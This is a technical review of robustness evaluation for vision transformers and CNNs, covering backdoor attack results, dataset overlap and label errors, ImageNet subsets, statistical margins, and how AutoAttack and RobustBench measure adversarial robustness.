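Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) report in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* that they pre-trained all five of their models on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet. Their reason was that large ViTs and BiT models overfit when trained from scratch on small datasets. The models were a ViT, a DeiT (a ViT variant with a more data-efficient training method), a VGG11, a ResNet18 and a BiT.

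Fewer than 10% of the training images were altered and relabeled as the target class. The table below covers BadNets and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

| Attack | Model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ViT | 98.93 / 98.47 | 98.68 / 96.46 | 86.46 / 98.02 |
| BadNets | DeiT | 98.82 / 97.82 | 98.55 / 95.62 | 87.76 / 95.77 |
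| BadNets | VGG11 | 93.44 / 96.95 | 98.05 / 91.21 | 61.94 / 88.57 |
| BadNets | ResNet18 | 96.77 / 97.17 | 98.86 / 94.33 | 68.67 / 96.16 |
| BadNets | BiT | 98.51 / 97.09 | 98.71 / 94.77 | 80.99 / 96.94 |
| WaNet | ViT | 97.88 / 99.98 | 99.08 / 99.74 | 77.48 / 99.99 |
| WaNet | DeiT | 97.92 / 99.99 | 97.55 / 98.27 | 83.90 / 98.53 |
| WaNet | VGG11 | 95.06 / 99.71 | 98.75 / 99.48 | 64.96 / 99.21 |
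| WaNet | ResNet18 | 96.31 / 99.92 | 99.28 / 99.74 | 68.23 / 99.98 |
| WaNet | BiT | 97.85 / 99.99 | 99.23 / 99.98 | 75.90 / 99.99 |

Both attacks work on every model. Doan and colleagues write that the ASR on ViTs is above 96% on all datasets, but the DeiT's ASR under BadNets is slightly lower (95.62% on GTSRB and 95.77% on Tiny ImageNet). They also suggest that patch attacks succeed slightly more often on ViTs than on CNNs. This holds on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on Tiny ImageNet the DeiT has a lower ASR than the ResNet18 and the BiT. The table gives one number per combination and no measure of spread, so gaps of one or two points could come from chance differences between training runs.

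The claim that the backdoored ViTs are about as accurate as clean ones is doubtful on Tiny ImageNet. The ViT scored 86.46% with the BadNets backdoor and 77.48% with the WaNet one. If the training settings were otherwise the same, both scores should be compared with the same clean baseline, and they are too far apart to both be close to it.

Doan and colleagues don't give the input size in their main text, but it must have been larger than CIFAR-10's original 32×32. In one test, they cut the images into squares and shuffled the squares, and their plots show squares up to about 60 pixels wide.

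### One attack, 99.98% or 10.07%

Gong and colleagues also tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-type model and got an ASR of 10.07%. Doan and colleagues had earlier reported 99.98% for the ViT and 99.99% for the DeiT. These earlier results make it hard to generalize Gong and colleagues' conclusion that WaNet does not work well on ViTs.

Resolution may be the cause. If Gong and colleagues warped the images after enlarging them, as they did when adding their own triggers, a shift of a fixed number of pixels would move the content only a seventh as far as it would at the original size. Their image quality figures fit this explanation. The peak signal-to-noise ratio between the original and warped CIFAR-10 images was 48.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change in pixel value of about 1/255. On Tiny ImageNet, where images are enlarged only 3.5-fold, the typical change was about 2.5/255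 and the ASR was 69.25%. However, WaNet's ASR was only 15.29% when they attacked a single source class on Tiny ImageNet, so resolution is probably not the only cause.

An ASR of 10.07% may mean that the attack had no effect, since a clean model's ASR on CIFAR-10 is 10% when the calculation includes images of the target class.

Doan and colleagues seem to calculate ASR over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. When they removed suspected poisoned images and retrained the ViT, its ASR fell to 10.01% on CIFAR-10 and 0.51% on Tiny ImageNet, and a single class makes up 10% and 0.5% of those test sets. Including the target class barely changes a high ASR. For example, 98.47% over all CIFAR-10 test images means about 98.3% over the images from the other nine classes.

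### Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet pre-training

A model pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 full-size training photographs per class, while Tiny ImageNet has 500 small ones. High clean accuracy after fine-tuning therefore comes partly from pre-training. Sun and colleagues reached 85.03% on Tiny ImageNet by changing only the last layer.

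It is harder to tell whether the model has also seen the evaluation images. Tiny ImageNet has 50 validation and 50 test images per class, while ImageNet-1k has only 50 validation images per class. At least half of Tiny ImageNet's evaluation images must come from outside ImageNet-1k's validation set, such as from its training set, its private test set or the wider ImageNet collection. The 50 per class that researchers use could still all come from the validation set. Anyone with both datasets can check by shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 64×64 and looking for matches.

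If a share $d$ of the evaluation images was in the pre-training data, clean accuracy rises by

$$d\,(a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{new}}),$$

where $a_{\text{seen}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies on seen and new images. For example, if half the images were seen and the model scores 95% on those and 83% on the rest, the reported accuracy is 89%, six points too high.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* tested for this kind of overlap and found that ImageNet's training set contains copies of test images from four standard datasets. Removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the accuracy of models that were already trained. The risk may be greater for Tiny ImageNet, because the model would have been trained on each copied photograph with the same label that it now has to predict. Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed copies of their own test images from the pre-training data, but Tiny ImageNet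 was not one of their test sets.

Overlap could change a ranking if only one model was pre-trained on ImageNet. It matters less when both were pre-trained on the same data, although larger models may memorize more of it. In the BadNets results of Doan and colleagues, the ViT's 18-point lead over the ResNet18 is probably too large for overlap alone to explain, but overlap alone could explain its 1.6-point lead over the BiT under WaNet. Overlap should affect ASR much less, because the trigger does not appear in the pre-training data.

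### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set. A model can classify these images correctly by memorizing their training duplicates. The percentage depends on how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates, and an earlier estimate for CIFAR-10 was 8%.

The largest possible effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has measured accuracy $A$ and labels every duplicate correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining images is

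$$A' = \frac{A-d}{1-d}, \qquad \text{so the drop is} \qquad A - A' = \frac{d\,(1-A)}{1-d}.$$

Applied to the clean accuracies that Mahmood and colleagues report, this gives:

| Dataset | Model | All test images | Without duplicates, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 99.1% | 99.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16 | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BiT-M-R101x3 | 91.8% | 90.9% |
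| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 74.2% | 71.3% |

The models' order stays the same. Duplicates could change it only if one model benefited from them much more than another. This could shift the gap between two of the best models by just under one point on CIFAR-100 and by less than a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10.

Duplicates can inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy because robust accuracy is lower. Removing them could lower a robust accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.4 points, and one of 30% on CIFAR-100 by at most 7.8 points. The actual drops would be smaller, since an attack will still break many of the duplicates. But adversarially trained models usually resist attacks much better on training images than on new ones, so duplicates could plausibly change the ranking of two defences whose robust accuracies are a point apart.

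Extra training data can bring in more copies of test images. Some teams add pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR was drawn. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search that removed about 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 copies of CIFAR-100 test images from that collection. Another team, using a looser definition, counted nearly 14 million near-duplicates of the 10,000 test images. A defence trained on extra images without such a search could have an unfair advantage.

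### Label errors

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. Model rankings stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the errors.

The label error rate on CIFAR-10 must be well below that average. A ViT-L/16 agrees with 99.1% of the test labels, so at most about 0.9% can be wrong, unless the model has learned to repeat the mistakes. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 6% for CIFAR-100.

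There are enough label errors to make small differences in clean accuracy meaningless. Mahmood and colleagues report 98.9% for the ViT-B/16 and 99.1% for the ViT-L/16 on CIFAR-10, a gap of about 20 test images, while up to 90 labels could be wrong. Label errors are much less likely to change a ranking by robust accuracy, where gaps are often several points. Researchers who attack only images that the model classified correctly also exclude most mislabelled images.

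### Unequal classes in GTSRB

By commonly quoted counts, each GTSRB class has 210 to 2,250 training images and 60 to 750 test images. Each track consists of 30 images of one physical sign, so the smallest classes have only two signs in the test set.

A model that fails on one of those two signs loses 0.24 points of ordinary accuracy, or 1.2 points if accuracy is averaged across the 43 classes. In the BadNets results of Doan and colleagues, the best and worst models on GTSRB differ by 0.81 points, or about 102 pictures. That gap is equivalent to three or four signs, so the ranking could easily change with a different average or a few different signs.

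The target class also affects the ASR if the count includes images that already belong to it. A clean model would then score 0.48% with one of the smallest classes as the target and 5.9% with the largest. Doan and colleagues' ViT had an ASR of 0.48% after retraining, which suggests that they chose one of the smallest classes. Gong and colleagues report 4.50% for WaNet on GTSRB, which could mean a weak backdoor or none, depending on the target.

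Gong and colleagues report an ASR of 95.98% for MEGATRON on GTSRB at a poisoning rate of 10%, which they define as a share of all training samples. That would be about 3,900 pictures with the target label, but the largest class has only 2,250. They must have added several altered copies of the same pictures or calculated the rate another way.

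## ImageNet, its subsets and its variants

Most ImageNet photographs are larger than 224×224 pixels, so they don't need to be enlarged for a standard ViT, as CIFAR images do. But running a strong attack on all 50,000 validation images takes a long time, and training on 1.28 million images takes longer, so many teams use only part of the dataset. A result reported "on ImageNet" may come from 500 attacked images or from 50,000, and some teams use only 10 of the 1,000 classes.

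### What "evaluated on ImageNet" can mean

Clean accuracy and attack results in the same paper often come from different sets of images. In *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?*, Medewar and Kavitkar (2023) compared a small DeiT (DeiT-S) with six fully attentional networks (FANs), ViTs with an extra attention step across feature channels. They measured clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images but attacked a random 1,000. Subramanya and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the whole validation set, but their attack success rate (ASR) covers 500 images, 50 for each of ten class pairs, so a single image changes the average by 0.2 percentage points.

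Random samples of about 1,000 images are common. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) used one to study large changes to an image that leave the model's answer the same, the reverse of an adversarial example. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) also attacked 1,000 validation images, but only ones that all the target models classified correctly.

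That filter likely makes the models look more robust than they are, because the images it removes are probably harder than average and easier to attack. The weakest model tested, a VGG16, has 71.6% clean accuracy, so the filter removes at least 28.4% of the validation images. The most accurate model, a hybrid of a ViT and a ResNet, scores 85.0%, so about one in six of the images it classifies correctly must be missing from the test because the VGG16 gets them wrong.

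Medewar and Kavitkar attacked only the sampled images that each model classified correctly, and FGSM succeeded on 38.27% of these for DeiT-S. DeiT-S has a clean accuracy of 81.57%, so its robust accuracy over all images would be about 0.8157 × 0.6173 = 50.4%. This calculation is not valid for the results of Aldahdooh and colleagues, because their 1,000 images are not a random sample of the images each model classifies correctly.

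Other teams use a fixed subset. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) chose 5,000 validation images, five per class, that a ResNet50 and a ViT-S both classify correctly. They promised to publish the list, and an appendix repeats their best attacks on the whole validation set. They measure the "fooling rate", the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. Some of their other target models probably misclassify a few of the 5,000 images before any attack. For those images, even a change to the correct label counts as a success.

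*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses the same 5,000 validation images as RobustBench. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) tests ViT, DeiT and Swin models on images from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial challenge.

### How large a gap has to be

At a measured accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images, ±1.4 for 5,000 and ±0.4 for all 50,000. The margin for n images is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

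The gap between two results has a wider margin, because both results contain sampling error. If the two samples are independent, it is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

In Medewar and Kavitkar's experiments, FGSM succeeded on 38.27% of the images for DeiT-S, 36.88% for FAN-small and 31.94% for FAN-base. Judging by the models' clean accuracies, the first two rates were measured on about 816 and 826 images. The 1.4-point gap between them has a margin of error of ±4.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The 6.3-point gap between DeiT-S and FAN-base has a margin of ±4.6 points and is probably a real difference.

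The order reverses under the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. With ten steps, the attack succeeded on 76.78% of images for DeiT-S and 81.37% for FAN-small, a gap of 4.6 points that is larger than its margin of ±3.9. Medewar and Kavitkar conclude that FANs are less susceptible to attack than traditional ViTs, but their results don't support this for FAN-small.

Testing both methods on the same images gives a tighter comparison. Let $b$ be the share of images that only method A breaks and $c$ the share that only method B breaks. The gap is $b-c$, and its margin is

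$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

When two methods are tested on the same images, those that both break, or that neither breaks, don't add to the error in the comparison. Suppose A breaks 500 of 1,000 images and B breaks 530. On two separate samples, the three-point gap would have a margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points. If the images are the same, and A alone breaks 20 while B alone breaks 50, the margin falls to ±1.6 points, which is smaller than the gap. Readers need the result for each image to calculate this margin, but papers rarely publish those results.

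Even with a paired test, the gap between DeiT-S and FAN-small would probably not be statistically significant. With about 820 shared images, it would be significant only if the two models had different outcomes on at most about 34. Two different networks, each with its own adversarial examples, are likely to differ on more images than that.

Claims of a new record often rest on small gaps. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) report 38.61% robust accuracy on ImageNet-1k for an adversarially trained Swin-B, which they describe as higher than RobustBench's best result at the time, 38.14%. Any score on 5,000 images is a multiple of 0.02 points, so unless 38.61 is a misprint, they didn't use exactly 5,000 images. Even if they used all 50,000 validation images, the 0.47-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, because the older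 score is based on only 5,000.

These margins account only for the choice of images. Retraining the model or starting the attack from a different random point can also change the result.

### Imagenette and other ten-class sets

Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. The software group fast.ai created it to let people test ideas in minutes. Mo and colleagues used it because adversarial training is slow.

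Imagenette has two versions, and the difference matters a great deal for pre-trained models. The first version kept ImageNet's split between training and validation images. In December 2019, fast.ai combined the two parts and split them again. Ultralytics' *ImageNette Dataset* lists 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images in the current version, 13,394 in total. Imagenette's ten classes have only 500 images in ImageNet's official validation set, so at least 12,894 of the 13,394 must come from ImageNet's training set. If the new split was random, about 96% of the current validation images come from that training set too. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-1k has already been trained on those images and their labels.

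Mo and colleagues noticed this and used the first version, which leaves few images to test on. All their Imagenette scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 validation images. In their comparison of training settings, Swin-B scored 74.6% with one learning-rate schedule and 74.4% with another, a difference of one image. Their main result is much less likely to be due to chance. Under attack, Swin-Ti, a smaller Swin, kept 71.8% accuracy and a ResNet50 kept 61.0%, a gap of 10.8 points with a margin of error of about ±5.8 points.

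ImageWoof is another ten-class subset, but all its classes are dog breeds. *AIM* (2025), a paper on making image models easier to interpret, describes it as deliberately harder than a random subset of similar size. The phrase "a ten-class subset of ImageNet" could therefore refer to a very easy test or a rather hard one.

Some teams choose their own classes for ImageNet subsets. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses an "ImageNet10" with one class for each of ten kinds of animal, such as a boa constrictor for snakes and a Labrador for dogs. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which is not about attacks, uses an ImageNet-10 and an ImageNet-20, each with its own class list.

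### There is more than one ImageNet-100

Several papers use the same list of classes for ImageNet-100. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) credits it to Tian and colleagues (2020). *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021) prints a full list and describes it as a random selection of classes adopted from earlier work. The class names in *AttriCLIP* (2023) and *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) match that list.

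The adversarial study *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* prints a different list of 100 classes, only six of which are also in the common list, including coyote and ski mask. Two random selections of 100 classes from 1,000 would share ten on average, so six is about what one would expect if the two teams chose separately. A third list, in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), includes macaw, barn, umbrella and lion, which are in neither of the others.

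The lists also differ in difficulty. The common list has 19 dog breeds, and the one in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* has 13. An untargeted attack on a dog image can therefore push it towards 18 similar classes with the common list, but only 12 with the other. Dogs also make up 19% of the test images in the first set and 13% in the second. Robust accuracies on the two sets are therefore not comparable, even with the same model design and budget.

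The split varies too. *AIM* gives about 128,000 training and 5,000 validation images, which matches ImageNet's own split for 100 classes. *Optimizing Distributional Geometry Alignment with Optimal Transport for Generative Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes about 1,000 training and 300 test images per class. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class but an average of roughly 1,300 training images, the sum of 1,000 and 300, so the test images were probably held back from its training set. This is harmless for a model trained from scratch on the other 1,000, but a model pre-trained on ImageNet-1k would be tested on its own training data, as with the current Imagenette.

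### Why fewer classes make a model look better

A classifier is right when the score of the correct class $y$ is higher than every other score. Let $S$ be the set of classes in the test. For a small ℓ∞ change, the budget that an untargeted attacker needs is roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\min}(x) \approx \min_{c \in S,\; c \neq y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_c}{\|\nabla f(x)_y - \nabla f(x)_c\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over class $c$, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. The attack succeeds if any wrong class overtakes the correct one, so the smallest ratio across the wrong classes sets the budget the attacker needs. ImageNet-1k has 999 wrong classes for each image, and Imagenette has nine. If a team takes a trained model and ignores the scores of classes outside $S$, the smallest ratio and the clean accuracy can only rise or stay the same. A model retrained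 on the subset has different scores, so this is a strong tendency for it but not a certainty.

The similarity of the classes matters as much as their number. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds, and the class most similar to the English springer is likely to be another spaniel. In Imagenette, the only other animal is the tench, so even the most similar class may be very different. ImageWoof also has ten classes, but they are similar because all are dog breeds.

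Mo and colleagues trained a Swin-B on both datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 8/255 | 96.40% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | Presumably 4/255 | 74.36% | 38.61% |

The paper compares its result with RobustBench, and its attack budget for ImageNet-1k appears to be the one RobustBench uses. If so, the model kept nearly twice as much accuracy on Imagenette as on ImageNet-1k, against an attacker with twice the budget.

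A model that always predicts the same class would score 10% on Imagenette, which has ten equal classes, but only 0.1% on ImageNet-1k. When Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B on Imagenette without gradient clipping, training failed, and the model scored 10.00% on both clean and attacked images, the same as always predicting one class.

By contrast, removing non-target classes can only make a targeted attack easier for a given model and target, because the attacker must make the model score the target class above all the others.

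### Label problems

*Pervasive Label Errors* estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, about twice the 3.3% average across the ten test sets it studied. That is at least 3,000 of the 50,000 images, or about 300 in a typical sample of 5,000. The gap between Mo and colleagues' Swin-B and the older RobustBench result is only about 24 images in 5,000.

Wrong labels mostly lower every model's score by a similar amount. A correct prediction on a mislabelled image counts as an error even before any attack.

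Attacking only correctly classified images avoids most wrong labels but not ambiguous ones, which are a bigger problem for untargeted attacks. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have a single label. A picture labelled "desk" may also show a monitor, and an attack that changes the prediction from "desk" to "monitor" counts as a full success even though both are correct. Some classes are also nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Robust accuracy on ImageNet-1k therefore partly measures how well a model maintains arbitrary distinctions, which is much less of a concern with ten well-separated classes.

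### Test sets for changed conditions

Researchers have built other test sets to measure how well ImageNet models classify pictures unlike those in the original validation set. These are the five best known, with their commonly quoted sizes.

| Test set | Images | Classes | How its creators built it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | 1,000 | Applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the 50,000 validation images | Tolerance of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage |
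| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Collected new photographs and kept ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Accuracy on unusually difficult natural photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Collected paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions | Recognition of objects without their usual texture |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Searched the web for black-and-white sketches of each class | Recognition from shape and outline |
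| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Repeated the original collection process with new photographs | Whether accuracy holds on a fresh sample |

The models first tested on ImageNet-V2 were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it than on the original ImageNet set, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and researchers usually let the model choose only among those 200. This raises accuracy, so the drop from ordinary ImageNet accuracy looks smaller than it would with all 1,000 classes. If a model was trained on a subset of ImageNet, even fewer of the test pictures are usable, because many show classes it never learned. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that ImageNet-R shares only 19 classes with the commonly used ImageNet-100.

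The standard score for ImageNet-C does not carry over to a subset either. For each corruption $k$, it adds up a model's error rates $E_{s,k}$ over the five strengths $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

$$CE_k = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,k}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's and averages the results. AlexNet's published errors are for 1,000 classes. A model that chooses among only 100 classes makes fewer errors because the task is easier, so dividing by AlexNet's errors would make it look too good. *Inverse Problems* uses an "ImageNet-100C" and therefore reports plain accuracy instead of mCE.

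### Why none of these sets contains an attacker

All five sets consist of fixed images, so every model is tested on the same ones. In an adversarial evaluation, the attacker instead computes a new perturbation for each model and image, refining it until the model fails or the compute budget runs out.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to show how much more an adversarial change can affect the score than a random change of the same size. With $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically change it by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a 224×224 picture, $n$ is 150,528, so the attacker's change is about 388 times as large. Corruptions need to be much stronger than adversarial changes to have any effect. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has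 a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20/255, while a common adversarial budget on ImageNet is 4/255.

Of these variants, ImageNet-A comes closest to an adversarial attack. Its "natural adversarial examples" are existing, unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Testing a different model on them resembles a very weak transfer attack with the ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

ImageNet-A is a poor way to compare ViTs with ResNets because its photographs were chosen from those a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero, and similar networks probably share many of its mistakes. A ViT that makes different mistakes would score higher even if it made just as many on an unselected set of photographs.

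### How ViT papers used them

Early papers on ViT robustness often reported results on these sets alongside adversarial attacks. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues' summary, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) covered natural corruptions, real-world distribution shifts and "natural adversarial" images as well as FGSM and PGD. It found that ViTs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as CNNs are, but more robust than CNNs of comparable size if they have enough training data. The attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one. Another early study compared ViTs with BiT models on corruptions, distribution shifts and natural adversarial examples.

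Later work gives little reason to take a good ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A score as a sign that a model also resists attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models for robustness to attacks and to natural changes, and found a trade-off between the two within the same architecture. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy, while pre-training on more data mainly helped with natural changes. A large pre-trained ViT can therefore do well on the five sets above and still fail against PGD.

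Robustness does not even carry over reliably from one corruption to another. *Inverse Problems* compares an ordinary ResNet-101 with a model that its authors trained on pictures with added blur and Gaussian noise. Accuracy is averaged over the five strengths on ImageNet-100C:

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-101 | Trained on blur and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 55.83% | 56.81% |
| Impulse noise | 51.05% | 54.11% |
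| Motion blur | 59.38% | 44.37% |
| Fog | 67.56% | 54.20% |
| Contrast | 58.61% | 43.69% |

The specially trained model is slightly better on noise and about 13 to 15 points worse on the other three, including a different kind of blur from the one in its training. The two models started from different pre-trained networks, so the training pictures may not explain the whole difference. Over all 15 corruptions, the ordinary ResNet-101 averages 62.3% and the specially trained model 55.3%. The ImageNet-C average alone doesn't show that the specially trained model is ahead on three kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation.

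## The standard robustness test, RobustBench with AutoAttack

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton started RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2020. Its organisers run the same attack program, AutoAttack, against every model they list, instead of testing the models on a fixed set of altered pictures.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because many published defences failed once someone else tested them. Most designers had tested their own defence with PGD, which can fail badly with the wrong step size or loss. AutoAttack leaves the user no settings to choose. It combines four attacks:

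1. APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and runs once for 100 steps.
2. APGD-DLR follows the same step-size rule with a different loss and aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that pushes the image into another class. It also tries nine classes for 100 steps each, and it succeeds if the change fits within the budget.
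4. Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes random changes to square regions of the image and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image that survives all four has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

### How APGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout. Large steps explore widely but overshoot, while small steps may never get far from the starting point. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which can move a pixel value across its entire allowed range, and halves the step when progress stalls.

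It checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of $N$ steps, checkpoint $j$ comes after $p_jN$ steps, rounded up, where

$$p_0=0,\qquad p_1=0.22,\qquad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06).$$

For 100 steps, this puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
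- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If APGD halves it at every checkpoint up to step 93, it ends at 0.125/255.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 to 37 models, depending on the loss, but the average gain was small. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

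### Why AutoAttack uses a second loss

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla f(x)_y + \sum_{c\neq y} p_c\,\nabla f(x)_c.$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_c$ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. A designer can cause this by scaling up the model's scores, which doesn't make the model harder to fool. For example, if a model gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 2, the first class has a probability of about 88%. Suppose that class is correct. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the other two probabilities fall to about $e^{-200}$ and $e^{-800}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

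The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f(x)_y-\max_{c\neq y} f(x)_c}{f(x)_{\pi_1}-f(x)_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with the target class and slightly changes the denominator. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting nine classes in turn beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.5 points.

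### Why every attack has to fail

An image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly and none of the four attacks finds an allowed change that fools the model. To save time, each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows how to calculate robust accuracy, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack. APGD-CE made it misclassify 19 of these, leaving 27, and APGD-DLR made it misclassify one more, leaving 26. Robust accuracy after the two attacks was therefore 26/50, or 52%. Under an ordinary PGD attack on the same images, it was 58%.

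The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in percent, for four CIFAR-10 defences. The first two use adversarial training. One is by Mądry and colleagues, and the other is from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The remaining two come from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) and *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020). The budget is 8/255 for the first two and 0.031 for the others.

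| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Unlabeled Data | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Neural Level Sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

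On the two adversarially trained models, the three white-box attacks give results within about two points of each other. On Neural Level Sets, APGD-CE barely works because the model's cross-entropy gradients are almost all zero. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and Square Attack does better than any of the gradient-based attacks. The average of the four results for that model would be 43%, more than twice the 18.50% of images that withstand all four attacks.

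Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose designers had published a robust accuracy. AutoAttack's figure was lower for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher for the remaining model, which its designers had tested using PGD with 180 restarts.

### What RobustBench keeps fixed

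RobustBench has lists for two norms and three datasets:

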